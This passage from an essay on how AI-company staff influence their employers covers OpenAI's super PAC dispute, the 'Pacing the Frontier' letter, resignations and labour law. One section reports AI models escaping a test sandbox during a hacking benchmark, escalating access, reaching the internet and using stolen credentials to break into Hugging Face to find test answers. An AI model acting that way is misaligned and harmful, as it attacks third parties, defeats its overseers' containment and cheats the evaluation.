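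In May they raised it with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at what Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* calls a tense meeting. They wanted the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a blog post that did so. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views."

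Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show the post to congressional staff. This was useful because people who advise politicians on AI safety lose credibility if their company's president is funding the other side.

But OpenAI had left out Lehane's role. He was among those who had advised on setting up the super PAC, and Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied that he had. The director of an affiliated group had also told the reporter in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Both organisations denied this, and OpenAI said that Lehane was not currently involved.

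The post didn't settle the matter inside the company either. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to describe the ten-day argument that followed, which included a warning that researchers would go to Anthropic. On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

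He never announced this publicly. The *New York Times* reported it on 30 September, more than three months later.

### How much did staff count?

The evidence that employees influenced this outcome is stronger than it is for the changes in the Pentagon contract. The executive himself mentions the effect on his colleagues in a dated message, and his earlier plan is on record because the super PAC had publicly expected the money. Outsiders rarely have both kinds of evidence. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter rules, said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind. The group has an obvious interest in saying so. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) mentions an intense backlash but does not separate the effects of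 internal and external pressure.

It is unclear whether staff pressure stopped the second cheque. The first quarter ended on 31 March without a payment, weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman may already have had doubts, and in a May interview he said that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may also just have been late, in which case staff may have turned a delay into a decision not to pay. The Brockmans declined to comment.

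Some employees also spent their own money. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance by mid-July. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. The Brockmans had given more than a hundred times as much as all seven, so the employees' gifts couldn't offset theirs. The gifts were still a much costlier signal than a signature, although most of the money came from one person. They also made the warning about Anthropic easier to believe. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the OpenAI employees who gave most were backing the same side as Anthropic's staff and executives.

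Brockman's reversal was limited. The first $25 million was about a third of what the super PAC had raised by the end of June, the month Bores narrowly lost his primary. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reported that the super PAC was still spending millions in October on candidates who oppose restrictions on AI. By then, Brockman had signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf. Giving in also saved him $25 million, so it was an unusually easy concession.

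### The Illinois bill

Employees had also complained about OpenAI's own lobbying. In April the company backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The protection would have covered developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

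By mid-May OpenAI had changed sides. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who represented the company, wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had been silent on that provision and some people had taken its silence for support. Her account is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", but it let the company retreat without admitting a reversal. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits.

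There is little evidence that staff caused this. They had expressed disappointment beforehand, but so had many outsiders, and experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggests that the company may have come to appreciate the stakes, or that Lehane was responding to the prevailing mood. No message like Brockman's has become public.

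Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Turner's proposal to Google lapsed partly because nobody had a duty to answer him. But the law covers catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't have helped with a military contract.

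### Between a private appeal and a protest

The argument over the super PAC is the clearest example of internal group pressure. Like a private appeal, it let Brockman give way without public humiliation, because he could apologise to colleagues and keep the decision out of the newspapers for three months. With the invented figures used earlier, an executive who would retreat in public only after 47 credible departures would retreat after 41 if the loss of face cost $10 million instead of $20 million. Such successes are also easy to miss, since without the leak outsiders would have seen only that a payment hadn't arrived.

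Like a protest, the Slack argument showed employees how many others agreed with them and raised the prospect of departures. Employees who could never have had lunch with the president could also take part. Posting on Slack takes almost as little effort as signing a letter, so an executive has the same trouble working out who is serious. But staff can respond to what the executive says, while a petition usually gets one answer, and its organisers have to start again if that answer is poor. OpenAI's statement of 1 June pleased some people, but those it left dissatisfied kept arguing until Brockman gave a more definite reply.

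Internal pressure seems to work best on matters that the company's leaders control. Brockman could decide alone what to do with his own money, and OpenAI could change its position on a bill by sending a letter. Changes to the Pentagon contract needed the Pentagon's agreement, and Altman got only those it didn't mind. In 2023, internal uproar over Altman's dismissal wasn't enough to move the board, which gave way only after staff made a public threat backed by Microsoft.

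Collective protest also depends on a forum that the employer owns. Google's moderators deleted posts about its work for Israel, while OpenAI's staff could criticise their president for ten days on the company's Slack. Sneha Revanur, head of the policy group Encode, told Fearn in July that the donations suggested employees felt able to oppose their leaders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

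## Combining private talks, public pressure and resignation

Employees can combine these approaches or switch between them. One approach can provide what another lacks, but it can also undo what another has gained. While Alex Turner was messaging Google's policy staff, some of his colleagues were collecting signatures. At OpenAI, the possibility that employees would leave gave weight to the internal argument over Greg Brockman's super PAC.

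In the invented contract example used earlier, cancelling would cost the company $50 million, plus $20 million in lost face after a public fight. Twenty people have credibly threatened to leave, but losing them would cost only $30 million, so the protest fails. Then someone the executive trusts suggests in private that the company keep the contract but add a limit that would reduce its value by $10 million. Agreeing quietly would cost another $5 million in lost face. If the limit would persuade the twenty to stay, the executive gives up $15 million to save $30 million. Without the protest, there would be no departures to prevent, and the suggestion would fail too.

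This arrangement can easily fail. If the organisers announce the limit as their victory, the loss of face goes back up to $20 million and the executive no longer gains by agreeing. If the twenty call the limit a sham and leave anyway, the limit gains the company nothing. The executive may also suspect that the trusted colleague is working for the organisers, and stop telling that person the company's plans.

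According to University of Notre Dame (2020), reformers inside governments also often need disruptive pressure from outside to overcome inertia and opposition, while movements need allies inside to turn their demands into laws and programmes. In *Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism*, Conner and Epstein (2007) make the same argument about campaigns against companies. They contrast Sea Shepherd, a conservation group that holds corporations in contempt, with Greenpeace, which has worked with Coca-Cola and General Electric, and conclude that movements need both kinds of group.

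### Experiments on radical and moderate factions

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable. Researchers can't easily tell which from real campaigns, because a faction may turn radical just when the moderates are winning. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) therefore ran two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

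The first experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each read about two animal rights groups in turn. The first group had either a moderate aim (better conditions on farms) or a radical one (an end to all use of animals), and it used either peaceful marches or tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries with blood. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

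Participants supported the moderate group slightly more if they had just read about a group with radical tactics, averaging 5.25 on a seven-point scale against 5.01 otherwise. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Both gaps are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants in the second experiment who had read about radical tactics were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event. The effect came from the other group's tactics, since its aims made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group.

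Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it didn't. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports similar losses in three other experiments, because people identified less with the movement. Evidence from real movements is also less encouraging about the benefit to moderates. *Waves of Contention*, which compares the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, found no positive effect from the radical flank, though moderates did connect the radicals with the conservative groups that had links to officials.

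These experiments differ from the situation an executive faces. Simpson and his colleagues measured the opinions of bystanders, who had nothing to lose, whereas an executive is the target and knows the people on both sides. The participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which the researchers admit makes a contrast between the groups more likely. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade people that the two groups are one. Management can do that easily when both groups work in the same building.

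The order matters too, and the participants encountered the radicals before the moderates. At Google in 2026, Turner had a detailed compromise while other employees demanded an end to all classified work, which is roughly the combination that should help the moderate. But the public letter came out on the day Google signed the contract, too late for anyone to see Turner's framework as the reasonable alternative to it.

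### Tempered radicals

Some employees combine the roles. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called them "tempered radicals" in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), meaning people committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism* contrasts them with people who leave, fall silent or assimilate, and gives an example of the strain they face. One woman wanted to campaign for childcare at work but feared she would lose a promotion by doing so. She also feared that waiting for the promotion would put off her concerns for too long.

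Meyerson and Scully began with 30 interviews. Meyerson then interviewed 182 people at three companies and 56 others who considered themselves agents of change. Meyerson (2004), *The Tempered Radicals*, reports that most of them work through small steps, such as getting recycling bins put under desks. She argues that a large and specific change, such as a shift in company policy, usually needs collective action, and that many people switch between small steps and collective action.

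Her best example is Barbara Waugh, a personnel director at Hewlett-Packard. In the 1990s the company's executives decided not to offer benefits such as health insurance to the partners of gay employees, who had been speaking out about the issue for a decade. Waugh, who is a lesbian, first thought of quitting. Then she concluded that the executives didn't understand how the policy affected people, so she collected dozens of stories from staff. One woman, whose partner was about to have a baby, was thinking of moving to a startup that would insure them both.

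Waugh turned the stories into a 25-minute play. Thirteen employees performed it for the personnel managers while a chorus read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits. Two weeks later they performed it for the chief executive and his staff. Employees gave about 60 performances in six months, many at the request of vice-presidents, and by then Hewlett-Packard had reversed its decision.

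The play was performed for managers and colleagues. It gave executives new information and a hint that good people might leave. It also let a vice-president present the reversal as a return to the company's values, by saying that homophobia was "not the HP way". It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Meyerson looked for people who had brought about change, so we can't tell from her interviews how many others tried something similar and failed.

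The benefits later spread through most large American companies. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford (2008) tracked their spread across the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2005. Employee activists mattered most among the early adopters. Other companies could discount those decisions when they came from companies known for yielding to activists. They took more notice when a company known for resisting activists offered the benefits. The title refers to President Nixon, whose anti-communist record protected him from looking weak when he visited Beijing.

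If AI companies behave like the companies that adopted partner benefits, a limit on military use will spread faster from a company that nobody considers soft. Rivals could easily attribute Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms to the company's character, but the same refusal from Microsoft or Amazon would have been harder to dismiss. The comparison is imperfect, though, because partner benefits were fairly cheap and no large customer was threatening to blacklist the companies that offered them.

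### Amazon's climate campaign

Amazon employees ran one of the industry's better planned campaigns. In late 2018, employees who owned Amazon shares filed a shareholder proposal asking the company to report how it would deal with climate change. Such a proposal is harder to ignore than a memo because the board has to put it to a vote or find legal grounds for leaving it out. Amazon's board opposed the employees' proposal.

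In April 2019 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a letter to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, and the board. More than 8,000 employees eventually signed it by name. In May the shareholder proposal lost but won about 30% of the vote, with the support of the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote. On 9 September the organisers announced a walkout for the 20th, the day of a worldwide climate strike. They wanted Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030, end custom cloud contracts that helped companies extract oil and gas, and stop giving money to politicians who denied climate change.

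On 19 September, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge. Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon by 2040 and ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans. Bezos said Amazon would keep serving oil and gas companies, and the walkout went ahead the next day.

The walkout probably didn't win the pledge, because an order for 100,000 vans takes longer than ten days to arrange. Amazon had invested in Rivian, the manufacturer, that February. A United Nations climate summit was also due to open four days after the announcement, which would explain the date just as well. The earlier stages of the campaign are more likely to have had an effect. For most of a year, investors and thousands of named employees had been asking Amazon's leaders for a climate plan, and that gives a company already working on one good reason to make it bigger and announce it sooner. Outsiders can't tell how much bigger. On the scale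 of outcomes used earlier, the pledge is a new procedure with some changed terms, and nothing changed on the oil contracts.

In November 2025 employees wrote again, this time about AI. According to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025), the signers ranged from cashiers at Amazon's Whole Foods grocery chain to IT support technicians. They accused the company of abandoning its climate goals to build AI. They asked for a public plan to run every data centre on renewable energy, a say in how the company uses AI, and a promise that Amazon's AI would not be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon called the claim about its climate commitments "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in nuclear and renewable energy.

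That letter looked much weaker to an executive than the one in 2019. It had about an eighth as many names, all of them secret, at a company that had more than doubled in size to 1.53 million people. Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before, so employees had reason to hide their names. The letter also came without a shareholder vote or a date for a walkout. Within months, Amazon Web Services and seven other companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

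The 2019 pledge is still in place, but the 2025 letter pointed out that emissions were higher than in 2019. Paoli reports that they rose 6 per cent in 2024, partly because Amazon was building data centres so quickly. Because the target date is 2040, emissions can keep rising for years without the company formally breaking its promise.

### A letter that executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint statement by AI staff in 2026, came a week after a bad security incident. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger internal research model had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests and was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym.

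The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of network software, gave themselves greater access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection, and worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials to enter its production systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training.

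The letter appeared on 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing progress, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

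The letter covered in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) had that many signers on its first day and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. Dario Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen (OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer), Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when ABC11 published *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

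Support was uneven across companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's workforce. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

### Why the executives signed, and why it asked Washington

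The executives could sign because they risked little by doing so. The letter accused no company, cancelled no contract and left the decision to slow down for later. Mowshowitz credits the wording, which let people who thought a slowdown premature support preparing for one, used the milder "pacing" instead of "pause", and didn't say how severe the risks were. Some signers had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

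Executives also contributed to the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he credited OpenAI's researchers. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement. It seems to have come out of successful private talks, though nobody has published them, whereas the Google letters started with staff who had failed to persuade management.

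Asking a government to act makes sense because of the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose two companies each value a world where both slow down at 8 and one where both race at 5. If only one slows, it gets 1 and its rival gets 10. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 1), so both race and end up with 5. A promise between them doesn't help unless each can check that the other is keeping it. Such a promise might also be illegal; Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, mentioned antitrust problems. A government can verify a slowdown and make it apply to every company.

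The AI Daily Brief reports that critics of the letter most often complained that employees were asking the government to do what they could do themselves. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky summed this up as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". Others suspected incumbents of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for decades, complained that the letter played down the danger. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed the letter but partly agreed with the first complaint. He wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

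### What the letter changed by 12 September

A good deal happened in the next six weeks, and much of it had causes older than the letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event | The letter's likely part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism | None, since it came first |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | None |
| 28 July | The letter appears, and Altman says in a podcast that companies may have to pace AI | Small, because Altman was responding to the breach |
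| August | OpenAI says it will slow development of its new model, Astra | Unclear, as OpenAI gave cybersecurity as the reason |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a much more powerful model than Astra | The opposite of what many signers wanted |
| 6 September | Pachocki favours voluntary steps to slow down, and binding rules | Possible, though he had already signed |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown now, and Altman agrees | Possible, alongside a resignation five days earlier |

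The September statements went well beyond the letter. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said Anthropic would take the first step whatever its rivals did, by giving evaluators the same access as employees. Altman also promised evaluators access.

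By 12 September, the letter's request for a government-backed effort to build the tools had produced mainly statements. The one definite gain was the promise on evaluators, which the letter hadn't asked for. Amodei had held much the same view in June, so staff can hardly claim to have persuaded him. I still wouldn't dismiss the letter, because employees at four competing companies, and their chief executives, learned from it how many others were worried. Schulman gave that as his reason for signing. Executives also put their names to a position that employees can now quote back to them, and Mayer and colleagues' findings suggest that managers find this kind of argument hardest to ignore.

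### Resigning in public, or staying

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 7 September with a long post on social media. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

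Two people still at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were. Their support made it harder for the company to describe Jacob as just a disillusioned engineer, and their posts would have drawn far less attention without his resignation.

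Berkowitz credits Coxon with pushing the safety debate into public view that week, but says Amodei's essay wasn't necessarily a direct response. The essay was nearly 4,000 words and extended what Anthropic had been saying since June, so Amodei may well have started it before Coxon resigned. The resignation could still have affected when he published it and how urgent it sounded. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish it, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as an argument for concentrating power in Anthropic.

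Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without quitting. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, was less open to staying in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The argument for leaving is that a safety researcher's work helps the company, whatever its purpose. It makes products easier to sell and lets executives tell lawmakers that serious people are handling the risks. People who leave can speak freely, and they stop earning shares whose value depends on the AI race continuing. If enough of them leave, the company has to slow down or explain why it hasn't.

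Hirschman makes the opposing point that an organisation loses its critics when they leave. Their replacements may be less concerned, and those who leave no longer see the test results. If Marks is right about senior staff, a mass departure on these grounds would leave decisions to the people who fear the technology least. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what Coxon said only because they had stayed.

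The effect of resigning depends largely on whether the company can release a model without the people who leave. Suppose 40 researchers need four weeks to test each new model, and 20 of them resign. If a law or a firm policy requires the full set of tests, the next release slips by about four weeks. If nothing requires it, the company can release on time after half the testing, and the product is less safe. Rules that make testing compulsory therefore also make safety staff's threats to leave more powerful.

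The weakness of staying to persuade is that employees can always save their influence for later, a problem Turner complained of at Google. They can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make them resign, and telling a manager and a few colleagues. For example, employees at Anthropic or OpenAI can find out whether outside evaluators have the access that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026, and say now what they will do if the evaluators don't have it.

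## What each route costs the people who use it

An employee who has decided what would make them resign may be dismissed before it happens. Dismissal ends most of their influence, because they can no longer question executives at staff meetings or have lunch with the chief scientist. AI companies have dismissed people who protested openly and people who raised concerns privately, though the protesters usually had a better idea of the risk.

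### Sit-ins and interruptions

On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California for nearly ten hours to protest against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Police arrested nine of them, according to HR Dive. Google had dismissed 28 people by 18 April (Alba and Love, 2024), and it dismissed more the following Monday. The organisers put the total above 50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fired at least 20 additional workers after last week’s Gaza protest* (2024), but Google gave no figure. It said that some participants had taken longer to identify because they wore masks and no badges. According to Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024), it said everyone it dismissed was "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings".

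Microsoft acted faster, dismissing two employees by phone a few hours after they held a lunchtime vigil on its Redmond campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024). In 2025 it dismissed at least seven more. Two had interrupted its anniversary celebrations in April. In May it dismissed Joe Lopez, a software engineer who had shouted at the chief executive, Satya Nadella, during a speech (Fortune, 2025). It dismissed four more employees in August, including two who had joined the sit-in at Brad Smith's office and learned of their dismissal by voicemail, according to Dawn. Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies and "significant safety concerns". In April it had told OPB (2025) that it asks employees to raise objections without disrupting the business.

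In 2026 lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces American labour law, reviewed two dismissals at Microsoft that match those of October 2024, though the agency blacked out the names. According to the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the employee who brought the complaint had regularly emailed senior leaders about the war in Gaza since 2023 and had helped to launch the No Azure for Apartheid campaign and its petition. Microsoft disciplined this employee for two offensive comments but tolerated the other messages and the petition. It dismissed the two organisers after they held an event on campus that security staff had repeatedly asked them to move.

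On this evidence, people who sign a petition are much less likely to be dismissed than people who disrupt a workplace. Companies can punish people in ways that are harder to see than dismissal. Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the 2018 Google walkout, said the following spring that Google had cut back their roles. Google denied retaliating, and both women left within months. Burris found that managers in ordinary workplaces rate people who challenge them as worse performers, so some signers have probably received worse reviews or missed promotions without ever being sure of the reason.

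A sit-in shows commitment even more clearly than a walkout, but the company can dismiss the participants, and the campaign loses its most committed members. Google dismissed about 50 people over the Nimbus protests and kept the contract. The 20,000 people who walked out in 2018 were much safer, since Google could not have dismissed a fifth of its staff.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the AI-evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice if something is wrong. Wang helped run a programme that sets out the evidence that a model is safe.

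A week later, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, saying they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. The company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was taking part in it. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. An executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on OpenAI's new model, Astra.

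OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. After the letter appeared, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

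Neither side disputes that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason for the dismissals, or that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's job. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, as OpenAI says, or still taking shape. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it has not described. It did not connect the dismissals with METR, but Korbak says the head of safety told him in person, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

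Outsiders can't settle this. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence about former staff, and the three researchers have reason to leave out whatever makes them look bad. But the researchers have made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict, such as the account of the email access, and OpenAI has answered only in general terms. The written policies from that summer and Balesni's messages to board members would be the best evidence.

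Balesni acted on the "understanding" that senior people supported his work, and most private influence relies on understandings like this. If an executive later withdraws that support or forgets it, the employee has no proof of it. A short email asking the executive to confirm what the employee may share, and with whom, would protect the employee better, although the executive might answer more cautiously.

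Safety staff at OpenAI had seen a similar dispute in January, when the company fired a senior executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, that she denies it, and that almost nobody could prove retaliation. People who object privately may never find out whether they lost their jobs for objecting, whereas protesters at least know what they did to provoke the company.

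### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, with or without a union. If a company fires them for this, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to rehire them and pay their lost wages. An employee who objects to what the company sells will probably have trouble using this law.

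The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect supervisors, managers or independent contractors. The directors and vice-presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai would therefore have had no protection even if the letter had been about their pay. A researcher who leads a team may count as a supervisor if the job includes hiring or disciplining people. The NLRB has also given up its authority over SpaceX. Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* reports that it dropped a case brought by former SpaceX engineers because another agency, which oversees railways and airlines, had claimed jurisdiction. Staff at xAI, which SpaceX owns, may have lost the act's protection too.

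To be protected, employees must also act as a group. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Does Labor Law Protect Employees Engaged in Political or Social Advocacy?*, the law generally protects people who express group concerns about their terms of employment or try to start group action over them. One person can qualify by speaking for others, but a researcher who tells the chief executive about a private moral objection usually can't.

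The main obstacle to legal protection is the subject of the protest. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets during a pay dispute, because the leaflets attacked its programmes and didn't mention pay. In 1978 it said a protest can be too weakly linked to employees' interests as employees for the law to protect it. The NLRB's lawyers relied on the 1978 ruling in the Microsoft case. They concluded that the organisers wanted to make Microsoft cut its ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for relief, and that none of this would improve anyone's working conditions.

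The employee had argued that selling to Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation and profits, and therefore employees' pay. The lawyers rejected this argument. Accepting it would have turned almost any disagreement about business strategy into a dispute about pay.

The campaign's petition included one demand about working conditions, which was for the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and their allies. The lawyers thought this was too remote from the event, because the invitation only linked to a web page that linked to the petition. A protest centred on a workplace demand would have a better chance of legal protection. In *Home Depot* (2024), the NLRB ruled that a group's action stays protected if working conditions are one of its aims, even when other aims matter more. The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse work on moral grounds might pass that test under American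 law. But an appeals court has warned employees against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one", and the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants to overturn *Home Depot*, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026).

Workers can lose legal protection even for a protest about pay because of how they carry it out. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer may dismiss workers who seize its building. In September 2026 the NLRB also ended a rule that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The sit-ins at Google and Microsoft would have been hard to defend whatever their subject.

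### Why the answer changes with the government

The general counsel, whom the president appoints, decides which complaints the agency prosecutes. If the general counsel declines, the employee can't take the same claim to court. The advice on Microsoft is an opinion from the general counsel's staff, and the board never ruled on the case. McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* quotes Hugh Murray, a partner at the firm, as saying a board under another administration could decide differently.

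The National Labor Relations Board's lawyers had taken a different view a few years earlier. In 2021 they were prosecuting Google for, among other things, firing employees who had protested in 2019 against its relationship with US Customs and Border Protection (Fortune, 2021). The hearings stopped as the parties argued over whether Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had to testify. In March 2022, Reuters' *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal* (2022) reported that the company had settled with six workers on undisclosed terms, so there was no ruling on whether the law had protected their protest.

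The hearings brought out documents on Project Vivian, Google's effort to discourage activism among its staff. But Kathryn Spiers, one of the dismissed engineers, told OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2022) that "there is no real recourse" against a company willing to fight in court.

The Nimbus protesters complained to the NLRB on 29 April 2024. The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a retaliation charge that eleven people filed that day, which was still open a year later. Microsoft's two organisers waited more than 20 months for the opinion that went against them. The NLRB does not appear to have ruled on the 2025 dismissals. An engineer who relies on the law to get a job back will probably need another one in the meantime.

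### Whistleblower laws

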